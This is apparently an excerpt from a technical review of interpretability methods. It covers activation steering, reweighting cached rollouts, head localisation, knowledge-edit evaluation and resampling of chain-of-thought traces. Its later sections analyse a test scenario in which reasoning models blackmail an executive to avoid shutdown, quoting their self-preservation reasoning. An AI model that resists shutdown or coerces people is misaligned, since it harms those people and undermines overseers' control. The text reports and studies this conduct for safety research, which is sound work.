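McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues tested this directly in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and used directions from sparse autoencoders to steer each reply towards an unrelated topic at every token. They adjusted the strength for each direction so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a restart only when the steered model explicitly began again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

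Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. In about half of these its last attempt was better than its first, so it recovered in 3.8% of all replies. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of replies. None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 replies without steering. With an instruction in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, Llama restarted in 31.7% of replies and recovered in 14.8%.

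McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the model was reacting to the steering or to its own off-topic words. They began new replies with the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies and let the model continue without steering. This removes the steering but keeps the earlier text, as when measuring a direct effect.

| Condition | Replies with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
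|---|---|---|
| Off-topic opening, steering off | 7.0% to 13.5% | about 95% |
| Same prompts, steering on throughout | 2% to 3% | about 50% |

The off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering inside itself. Continued steering made restarts rarer and less successful. (The restart rate with steering is lower here than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, which excluded prompts where the model had corrected itself early.)

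McKenzie and colleagues also argue that recent on-topic text only partly explains how the model stays on topic after a restart. In tests based on 447 episodes in which the model had recovered, continuations under steering scored an average of 8.7 with no opening text and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, while the text that followed the model's own restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement, and that the rest could come from the specific wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

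But the comparison is biased against the ordinary opening. The 447 episodes were selected because the model recovered in them, so their continuations were bound to score well. The continuations after the ordinary opening were new samples, not selected by outcome. A fairer test would keep each correction, sample several new continuations from it under steering, and average all their scores. Until someone does this, the higher score is weak evidence for an internal mechanism of resistance.

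McKenzie and colleagues provide better evidence that particular features affect restarts. They identified 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers, and set them to zero during steered generation. The restart rate fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, whereas removing random features with similar activity didn't reduce it. This is an on-policy causal test, but it doesn't show what the features do. About half of them were equally or less active on off-topic text.

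The 3.8% probably underestimates recovery, because it leaves out replies that return to the question without comment. The researchers tried to count these cases with a second scoring method, but it was unreliable. A human gave an average score of 3.3 to replies that the method had rated 8 or more out of 10 for recovery. Llama 3.3 70B is also an older model that wasn't trained for long reasoning, and reasoning models often correct themselves even without steering.

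### Reweighting cached rollouts

Cached rollouts can sometimes replace live ones, even though their text is fixed. The method is to give more weight to replies that the intervention would make more likely. For a reply y of T tokens, let

w(y) = Πₜ π₁(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Then

E[R(Y₁)] = Σ π₁(y) R(y) = Σ π₀(y) w(y) R(y) = E[w(Y₀) R(Y₀)]

A researcher can compute the last expression using only the unsteered model's rollouts, their outcomes, and the token probabilities from replaying each rollout with the intervention on and off. The weight includes the effect of changed text because it applies to the whole reply.

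In a simplified version of the lock question, the first word determines the rest of the reply. Without steering, the chatbot begins with "I" 60% of the time and refuses. It begins with "Sure" 30% of the time and another word 10% of the time, and in both cases it answers. Steering changes these figures to 75%, 15% and 10%. Refusals therefore get a weight of 0.75 / 0.6 = 1.25, replies that begin with "Sure" get 0.5, and the others get 1. Among 1,000 cached replies, the 600 refusals count as 750, which gives the correct steered refusal rate of 75%.

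Reweighting works only if the unsteered model could write every reply that the steered model might write. Top-p sampling can violate this condition because it excludes unlikely tokens, and greedy decoding leaves only one reply to reweight. The researcher must also know the probability with which each reply was generated, so the method can't use replies that people wrote.

The practical difficulty is that a few replies can end up with nearly all the weight. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

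n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

which equals the number of replies n if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single reply has all the weight. In the lock example it is about 900 out of 1,000. For longer replies, suppose that the log-ratios of individual tokens are uncorrelated and have variance v. Their sum over T tokens has variance Tv and is roughly normal, so w is log-normal. Weights average 1 under the unsteered policy, which means that log w must have the mean −Tv/2. It follows that E[w²] = exp(−Tv + 2Tv) = exp(Tv), and therefore

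n_eff ≈ n · exp(−Tv)

With v = 0.01, or changes of about 10% in the probability of a typical token, 1,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 610 at 50 tokens but only 7 at 500. Correlated changes can reduce it further. If the first few tokens determine the outcome, the researcher can multiply the ratios for those tokens alone and keep most of the effective sample size.

Software differences can use up much of this allowance. The differences that Yu and colleagues measured in a dense model amount to a variance of 0.006, even without an intervention. Both probabilities in each ratio should therefore come from the same program.

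Reweighting doesn't work when steering is strong. In Vitenko's replayed answers, about 24 tokens per answer came straight after a steered break, and their median probability ratio was 793, or 6.7 on the log scale. The log-weight of a typical steered answer would then exceed 100, so a cache of unsteered rollouts would almost never contain an answer like it. The effective sample size (n_eff) may not reveal this problem. If the steered model would never write any of the cached replies, the weights may all be tiny and similar, which makes n_eff high. It therefore helps to check that the weights also average about 1.

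### The first-order estimate

For very small interventions there is a simpler formula. Let α be the strength of the steering and π_α the policy at that strength. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

d/dα E[R(Y_α)] = Σ π_α(y) R(y) · d/dα log π_α(y)

At α = 0 this is E[R · G], where

G(y) = Σₜ d/dα log π_α(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Probabilities always sum to 1, so the average of G is zero and E[R · G] is the covariance of R and G. The estimate is therefore

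E[R(Y_α)] ≈ E[R(Y₀)] + α · Cov(R, G)

Reinforcement learning uses the same step to train models. Schmidt describes it for text generators, with the model's weights in place of α.

Under the formula, a small push raises the refusal rate if it raises the log-probability of the tokens in refusals more than that of the tokens in other replies. In the lock question, suppose steering raises the log-probability of "I" at a rate of 0.25 per unit and lowers that of "Sure" at a rate of 0.5. Then G averages 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0, and its covariance with refusal is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so steering with α = 0.1 should raise the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points.

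*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) also uses a first-order approximation. It measures how moving an activation changes the probability of words that express a concept, such as "cannot" for refusal, and adds up the changes across output positions. To estimate the effect on a finished reply, a researcher also has to account for how each token affects the text that follows. A small change in the probability of a neutral word such as "First" could matter more than a large change in "cannot" if replies that begin with "First" nearly always end in compliance. The covariance includes this later effect because R depends on the finished reply.

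When the formula applies, it can be more precise than a live test. For example, a cache might hold 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each, half of them refusals, and steering might change a typical token's probability by only 1%. The variance of the log-weight is then 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, so the effective sample size is still about 950. The standard error of the estimated effect is roughly 0.5 × √0.05 / √1,000, or 0.35 percentage points. Comparing 1,000 new live rollouts with steering to 1,000 without it would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The cached estimate is more precise because it uses the same replies for both policies, which avoids the random variation between two separate sets.

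However, the slope at α = 0 doesn't predict the effect of stronger steering. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the strength, Llama restarted more often as the strength rose, up to a peak a little below the strength used in the main experiment, and then less often as its replies broke down into repetition.

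## Locating a behaviour on fixed responses and steering there

To steer a behaviour, a researcher must first choose where to intervene, and testing every option live takes a lot of work. In a model with 1,600 attention heads, steering each head on 50 prompts means generating and judging 80,000 replies for a single steering strength. Researchers therefore usually rank heads or layers on fixed text, which only has to be replayed through the model, and then steer the highest-ranked ones.

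Such a ranking is useful for steering only if it predicts where an intervention will change what the model writes.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

*Causal tracing* is activation patching applied to facts. Suppose a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

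The developers of ROME, a method that replaces a fact by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer, used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing also predicts the best layer for individual facts. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. Their main measure of success was

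rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

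They suggest that tracing identifies where a fact is during an ordinary run, but that an edit elsewhere can override it. Both measures are probabilities of fixed answers, so this mismatch does not come from generation. A localisation can fail to predict the effect of a different intervention even when the text stays the same.

### Successful edits at random heads

Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is located by intervening at that location and showing that the behaviour changes. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines how strong this evidence is. Wang and Veitch repeated the Inference-Time Intervention experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The method trains a probe on each head to distinguish truthful from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.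 It then steers the 16 heads with the most accurate probes while the model generates text.

Early evidence seemed to support the localisation. Wang and Veitch steered the 16 probe-selected heads and, for comparison, 16 random sets of 16 heads, using each head's own difference of means. Steering the probe-selected heads gave answers with a much higher combined score for truthfulness and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect.

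However, the probes and the steering vectors came from the same activations. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its difference of means is probably mostly noise, so steering can fail there even if a better vector would work. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Their edit adds the following to the residual stream at each layer:

(a · o) · Σ W_h b_h

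Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that converts head h's output into a change to the residual stream. The sum includes only the chosen heads. The trained vectors b_h set the direction of the edit, and a · o sets its strength at each token. Training raised the probability of TruthfulQA's truthful answers relative to its false ones.

Making these edits to the probe-selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads together, but random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 heads would work equally well, although with only 24 tested, the true number could be from about 70 to 430.

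One likely reason is that all heads write to the same residual stream, so an edit at one head can give later layers something they would normally get from another. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model ordinarily produces the behaviour at that head. But the result doesn't rule out a special role for the probe-selected heads, because training on thousands of answer pairs may make a head do something it didn't do before. Disabling the probe-selected heads during generation would be a better test of whether the behaviour normally depends on them.

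On fixed text, even with trained edits, the probe-selected heads were still slightly better than random heads at making the model give the dataset's truthful answers a higher probability than its false ones. This advantage didn't carry over to generated answers. Wang and Veitch explain that when the dataset is off-policy, both answers can be very unlikely. Making the truthful answer ten times as likely as the false one has little effect on what the model generates if it would write either only once in a million replies.

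### Ranking heads on the model's own replies

*Generative causal mediation* addresses part of this problem by using replies that the model wrote itself. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, tested it on three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. For example, one prompt asks for an answer in prose and the other for an answer in verse.
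2. Let the model answer both prompts with greedy decoding. Call the prose prompt and its reply p₀ and r₀, and the verse prompt and its reply p₁ and r₁.
3. Replay both replies after p₀, replacing one head's output with its output for p₁.
4. Calculate log π(r₁ | p₀, patch) − log π(r₀ | p₀, patch), and average it over the pairs.
5. Repeat this for every head and rank the heads by their scores.

The score doesn't subtract the same difference without the patch, but that difference is identical for every head, so it wouldn't change the ranking.

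The verse reply is off-policy after the prose prompt, but it is a sensible choice because it resembles what the model would write if the steering succeeded.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then steered the highest-ranked heads, only at the prompt positions, and let the model write freely. They used three methods: adding the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, replacing the activations with a scaled average, and training the edit (ReFT). Llama 3.1 70B judged the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it received the highest mark for the intended behaviour, for relevance and for fluency. These judgements agreed with a human's 87% of the time on average.

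For each method they tried 12 fractions of the heads, from 1% to all of them, and ten strengths. Averaged over all these settings, the three models and the three steering methods, the success rates were:

| Intended behaviour | Heads ranked by patching | Heads ranked by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmless request | 34% | 23% | 18% |
| Criticise a poem the user loves | 63% | 60% | 50% |
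| Answer in verse | 24% | 20% | 14% |
| All three | 40% | 34% | 27% |

The ranking used only fixed text, while the success rates came from generated replies, so this is good evidence that locating a behaviour on fixed text can help predict where to steer. A faster version of the method, which estimates every head's effect from gradients instead of patching each head in turn, also averaged 40%.

The advantage depends strongly on the steering method. Adding the difference of means succeeded 51% of the time on average with heads ranked by patching, 37% with heads chosen by probes and 32% with random heads. With ReFT, the averages were only 31%, 29% and 24%. This fits Wang and Veitch's finding that the choice of head matters less when training can adapt the edit to that head. In some cases, probe-selected heads did better than those ranked by patching. For example, steering Qwen1.5-14B towards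 verse with scaled averages succeeded 45% of the time with probe-selected heads but only 20% with those ranked by patching.

Averages over so many settings mostly reflect how easy it is to find a setting that works. The methods compare differently at their best settings. On Qwen's refusal task, steering 5% of the heads with the difference of means reached 90% success when the heads were selected by the patching-based ranking, compared with 56% for probes and 68% for random selection. At 10% of the heads, however, random selection reached 94% and the ranking 88%. Steering every head at the lowest strength also reached 94%. The ranking is therefore most useful when a researcher wants to change as few heads as possible. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that steering all the heads worked just as well in some cases.

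They used the same 50 prompt pairs to rank the heads, calculate the steering vectors and produce these results. On new datasets, the best settings succeeded in 40% to 80% of replies for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for criticism. These tests appear to cover only heads ranked by the new method, so it is unclear whether its advantage over probes and random heads holds on new datasets.

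The intervention used to rank the heads also affects how well steering works. When the researchers set each head to zero instead of patching it, steering the resulting top heads succeeded only 26% of the time, about the same as steering randomly selected heads. Zeroing a head tests whether the model needs it, but steering a head the model needs won't necessarily push the model towards a new behaviour. An earlier workshop abstract by the same team, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, reported that all the variants beat the baselines, but the fuller results don't support this for zeroing.

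A ranking of this kind can still go wrong because it adds up changes in log-probability over the whole reply. Suppose a chatbot begins its answer to the lock question with "I" only 10% of the time, always refuses when it does, and never refuses otherwise. The researcher replays a stored refusal of 100 tokens. Patching head A leaves the log-probability of the first token unchanged but raises that of each of the other 99 by 0.1, for a total of 9.9. Patching head B raises the probability of "I" from 10% to 60%, which adds only log 6, or about 1.8. Head A ranks far above head B, even though patching head A leaves the refusal rate at 10% and patching head B raises it to 60%.

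Sankaranarayanan and colleagues don't compare their ranking with one based on live generation, so their results don't show how often the ranking is wrong in this way. A researcher could check by individually testing a few dozen heads from different parts of the ranking on replies the model generates freely.

### Tracing the effect of a refusal vector

Replay can also help explain how an existing steering vector works. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this for refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to refuse harmless requests and, with the vector reversed, to answer harmful ones.

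They first had each model write steered replies, then replayed the replies with and without the vector. At each position they compared the most likely next token in the two runs. Where the tokens differed, they measured the gap between the two tokens' *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They then used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the change in this gap.

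A small part of the network accounted for most of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues kept the steered activations on the most important connections and set all the others to their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the change in the logit gap. Random selections with twice as many connections recovered less than 10%. Vectors produced by three different methods used largely the same connections, although the vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosines of 0.10 to 0.42).

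All these figures come from fixed text and cover only prompts on which steering had changed the behaviour. Recovering 85% of the change in the gap doesn't mean recovering 85% of the refusals. If steering moves the gap between "I" and "Sure" from −2 to +1, recovering 85% of that change gives +0.55, so greedy decoding still chooses "I". If steering moves the gap only from −2 to +0.3, recovering 85% gives about −0.05, and the model chooses "Sure", as it would without steering.

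Cheng and colleagues tested a different part of their explanation during generation. Almost none of the most important connections led to attention queries or keys, from which a head computes its attention scores. If connections to queries and keys are unimportant, the steering vector should still work when it can't affect the attention scores. They therefore ran the model twice for each new token. They recorded the attention scores in an unsteered run, inserted them into a steered run, and took the next token from the steered run.

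Freezing the scores in this way weakened the effect of steering on generated replies by an average of 8.83 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 15 across the three models and two sets of requests. Freezing the attention values instead weakened it by 64 points. Here the replay correctly predicted the result of a live intervention.

The 8.83 points measure only the vector's immediate effect on attention scores. The unsteered run still takes as input the text the steered model has written so far, so steering can also change the scores through that text. The test also doesn't confirm the 85% figure, because confirming it would require the model to generate replies with steering restricted to the selected connections.

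### Features that predict and features that control

Probes did worse than patching at choosing heads for steering. In the tool-use experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, a direction predicted perfectly but steered poorly. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy", a term it credits to Wattenberg and Viégas.

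They compared several methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried to make each model mention one of ten topics, such as coffee or yoga, while continuing an open-ended prompt, and checked whether the word appeared in the 30 tokens generated. They trained probes on pairs of sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT, and the probes identified every topic with 100% accuracy on test data. Even so, steering with the probes' directions required large changes to the activations. Steering with sparse autoencoders, whose features come from unlabelled activations, also required large changes.

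The *logit lens* worked with smaller changes. It converts an activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, using the matrix that the model applies after its last layer. Bhalla and colleagues raised the score for "coffee" and converted the result back into an activation. The logit lens and a trained variant called the tuned lens succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time without making the text much less coherent.

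This test favours the lenses, because they directly promote the word the test counts. The researchers couldn't use the logit lens to make a model write in French, for example, because a language doesn't correspond to a few tokens. In the three models where the researchers could try it, asking for the topic in the prompt produced more coherent text than any of the interventions.

A short calculation shows why prediction and control can come apart even when a probe is perfect. Let h be an activation, u a direction of length 1, and g the gradient of the log-probability of the desired token with respect to h. Adding a small amount α of u changes the log-probability by about

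α (u · g)

Training a probe makes u · h different for texts with and without the property. The training doesn't involve g, which depends on what the later layers do with the activation. A direction can therefore separate texts that have mentioned coffee from other texts while having almost no effect on whether the model mentions coffee next.

Features in a sparse autoencoder have a further complication, because each one has two directions. With an encoder direction e, a decoder direction d and a constant c, the feature's activation is typically

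z = max(0, e · h + c)

Researchers usually label the feature by looking at texts on which z is high, so the label depends on e. Steering adds d, so its effect depends on d · g. A label can therefore describe the input accurately and still be a poor guide to the effect on the output. Labels can also be wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes also responded to beans, and steering with such a feature only sometimes increased mentions of coffee.

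They suspect that probes and sparse autoencoders tend to represent tokens the model has already read, while the lenses represent the token it is about to write. The directions they measured are consistent with this, since sparse autoencoder edits were nearly at right angles to lens edits on the same topic, even when both succeeded.

Someone who wants to steer with an autoencoder feature should therefore choose it by its effect on the output instead of by its label. Ranking features by d · g takes little compute, but it covers only the next token, so the best candidates still need testing on freely generated replies. Another option is to use features trained with labels for steering. Bhalla and colleagues tested a set of these on Gemma 2 2B, and no other features outperformed the lenses. The set came from AxBench, a separate benchmark of steering methods, which also found that simple baselines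 outperform sparse autoencoders.

### Knowledge edits judged by replay and by generation

Replay can also mislead researchers when they evaluate an intervention. In research on editing facts, they usually test an edit by replaying the desired answer and counting how many of its tokens the edited model ranks first.

Suppose the desired answer has four tokens. The edited model gets the first token right 40% of the time, and it gets each later token right 98% of the time if the tokens before it are correct. In a replay, its average accuracy is (0.40 + 3 × 0.98) / 4, or 84%. When it generates the answer itself, it gets all four tokens right only 0.40 × 0.98³, or 38%, of the time.

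Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual test with a more realistic one for six editing methods and three models. On questions that the models had originally answered wrongly, the methods had an average success rate of 95.6% in replay. When the models wrote their own answers and another model judged them, the average was 38.9%. The results for Llama 2 7B show that the order of the methods can change too:

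| Editing method | Replay | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 22% |
| GRACE | 98% | 1% |
| ROME | 96% | 59% |
| MEND | 94% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 93% | 55% |

GRACE looks slightly better than ROME in replay but almost never works in generation. Yang and colleagues explain that models edited with GRACE or WISE often give the correct answer and then continue with false information. The usual test can't detect this because it stops at the length of the desired answer.

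Replay doesn't account for the whole difference, since the realistic test also added instructions to the prompt and replaced token counting with a judge. With Llama 3 8B, the added instructions alone reduced GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, while replay, the cut-off and the scoring stayed the same. They reduced the scores of the other four methods in this comparison by only 5 to 7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude from their controlled tests that replay and the cut-off cause most of the overestimation.

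A similar problem affects tests of *locality*, which check whether an edit has left unrelated facts alone. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, let an unedited Llama 3 8B answer 2,000 questions freely, and another model judged that it knew only 33% of the facts. The replay test gave a token accuracy of 40.6% on the known facts and 37.6% on the unknown ones, so it barely distinguishes between them. Much of an answer can be predictable from its beginning. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

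This can make a damaging edit look harmless. Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts at once with each of ten methods and tested the models on unrelated questions. After editing with one method, AdaEdit, the model's most likely next token was the same as before on only 13.8% of the questions. Yet its token accuracy rose from 38.6% to 48.0%, the highest of the ten methods, which on its own would suggest that the model had become better at unrelated facts.

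Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's next-token predictions before and after the edit, without using a reference answer. This avoids feeding the model part of the answer, but it still measures only the first token of a reply, so it could miss a model that begins its answer as it did before the edit and then goes wrong, much as the models edited with GRACE and WISE did.

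## Resampling a reasoning trace and editing it by hand

Reasoning models write out a *chain of thought*, or reasoning trace, that is often thousands of tokens long before they answer. Researchers can change this trace and let the model continue from it, without directly changing its activations. The difference between fixed text and live generation is easier to measure here than inside the network, because the intervention and its effects are both text.

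In one test scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company. It reads that an executive will shut it down at 5pm and that he is having an affair. Some models then threaten to reveal the affair. Their reasoning may include the sentence "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would take as the cause of the threat. To check this, a researcher has to test what the model does without that sentence.

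### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an assistant with 175 billion parameters relied on its reasoning. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

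In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those people owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6% and chose a wrong answer.

A changed answer shows that the model used the altered text, but an answer can stay the same either because the model did not use its reasoning or because it corrected the mistake. The traces in these tests averaged four sentences, which left little room for correction, but reasoning models now write much longer ones. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors and measures how much they constrain the text that follows.

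### Regenerating from a chosen point

Researchers can keep the reasoning up to some point and let the model write many new continuations from there, instead of editing the text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this at every token of GPT-3.5's answers, sampling 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%.

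In one question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. When its response was resampled from points before the model wrote a name, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Once it had written "Mia", nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The model's confidence in its leading answer was about 40% at the first token and almost 100% at the last, so a measurement at the end would not have shown the earlier uncertainty.

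Abrupt changes like this appeared in 63% of the answers on one letter puzzle and in none on a coin-flip task, with 30 questions for each. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already favours likely continuations, so this seems to count probability twice and may make the changes look more abrupt than they were.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead of tokens. For a sentence Sᵢ, they compared the final answers in 100 rollouts that kept the sentence with those in 100 rollouts where the model wrote a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. Their measure, *counterfactual importance*, is

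importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where A is the answer with the original sentence, A′ is the answer with the replacement, and D_KL is the KL divergence. The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ excludes replacements that mean nearly the same as the original, since these reveal little about its effect.

They compared this with the older method of interrupting the model and forcing an answer. In one test problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13 when the model could finish its reasoning, but not when it was forced to answer immediately, because it hadn't yet done the calculation.

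The same difference appeared across 20 traces on ten mathematics problems. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while planning and backtracking had the largest effect on completed rollouts. A researcher who ranked sentences by their effect on forced answers would therefore miss the decisions that led to the calculations.

Bogdan and colleagues also replayed fixed traces with all attention to one sentence blocked, and recorded how much the token probabilities changed in each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention in a fixed trace measures only a direct effect, while resampling measures the total effect. Sampling noise also lowers the correlation, and blocking attention puts the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

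Even between measures that use full rollouts, the choice of comparison matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as its *advantage*, the change in the expected outcome when the model takes that step. Let the model write sentence S with probability q, and let Q(S) and Q(other) be the success rates after S and after its alternatives. The expected success rate before the step is qQ(S) + (1 − q)Q(other), so

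advantage(S) = (1 − q) · [ Q(S) − Q(other) ]

If S raises the success rate from 20% to 80% but the model writes it 95% of the time, its advantage over the average rollout is only 3 points. Counterfactual importance measures the full 60-point difference, but only about 5 of 100 rollouts would contain an alternative to S, so the estimate is noisy.

### Removing an idea that comes back

A model can write a deleted idea again later, so removing one sentence may not remove what it expressed. Macar and colleagues developed two measures to deal with this and applied them to the blackmail scenario, using four reasoning models (two from Qwen, one from DeepSeek and an Nvidia model based on Llama). For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts from every sentence. Another model sorted the replies into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

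The first measure, *resilience*, counts how often an idea survives removal. The researchers resample from the target sentence and look for the closest match in the new reasoning. If the match is close enough, they move to that sentence and resample again. They stop when the idea no longer appears, or at a fixed maximum. If the idea returns with the same probability r each time and the maximum is high, the expected count is

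r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about 1 to 4. On this simplified account, even these ideas came back 50% to 80% of the time. Resilience also depends on where the idea appears, because an idea removed early has more text in which to reappear.

The second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

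importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points if a model blackmails in about half its rollouts. Planning sentences scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision to blackmail comes from recognising leverage and making a plan, and that statements about survival mostly rationalise it.

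The evidence about planning is weaker than it looks. The original measure selects rollouts by the replacement sentence alone, before the model writes the rest, so the continuations are still a fair sample. The stricter measure selects them by all the text that follows. Suppose that removing a sentence containing a blackmail plan lowers the blackmail rate from 70% to 60%, and that the model always writes out such a plan before it blackmails anyone. Keeping only the rollouts without a plan then discards all 60 blackmail cases in every 100 rollouts, so removing the sentence seems to prevent blackmail entirely.

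This bias matters less for sentences about self-preservation, because a model can plan blackmail without mentioning its survival. The small effect of those sentences is therefore the more reliable result. It doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, though, because the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt and the model can act on them without writing down why. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say it isn't definitive, because their measures don't examine the model's internal representations.

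### Inserting a sentence

Macar and colleagues also tested whether added sentences could deter a model from blackmail, or from whistleblowing in a related scenario. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the approach. They came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
- They took some from other models' reasoning.
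- They took some from the same model's reasoning in a different context.
- They resampled the rest, by having the model continue from the chosen position many times and keeping sentences with the intended meaning.

They inserted the sentences at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance. Sentences from the first three sources changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour completely. Inserting sentences at random positions produced a similar pattern.

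The immediate effects differed much less. The researchers looked at the 128 characters on each side of the insertion and classified the model's response:

| Source | Blackmail: plan shift | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 64.7% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
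| Other model | 64.2% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 3.8% | 25.7% |
| Same model, other context | 62.0% | 10.3% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 67.4% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 5.5% | 7.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the others. That difference is too small to explain the large difference in final outcomes.

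Part of the explanation may be that a plan can shift in any direction. In one example, the model was considering the passcode needed for the shutdown when the researchers inserted the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered telling others about Kyle's behaviour so that the company would remove him. This counts as a plan shift, but it brings the model closer to whistleblowing. Another continuation moved from interfering with the shutdown to warning the board about strategic risks after the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative". A model can also change its plan for a sentence or two and then return to the old one, which a window of 128 characters would miss.

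On mathematics problems, handwritten sentences had an immediate effect more often than resampled ones. They shifted the plan in 64.7% of cases, against 55.1% for resampled sentences, and had no effect in 9.2%, against 32.3%. Resampled sentences scored higher on a separate measure of the size of the effect, at 3.84 out of 5 against 3.49. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. For example, a sentence such as "check the sign" makes sense in almost any calculation.

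### Fluency or content

Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effects of off-policy sentences to a shift away from text the model would normally write, which can trigger error correction. This is plausible because some models can detect text inserted by someone else. But resampling also changes the sentences' content.

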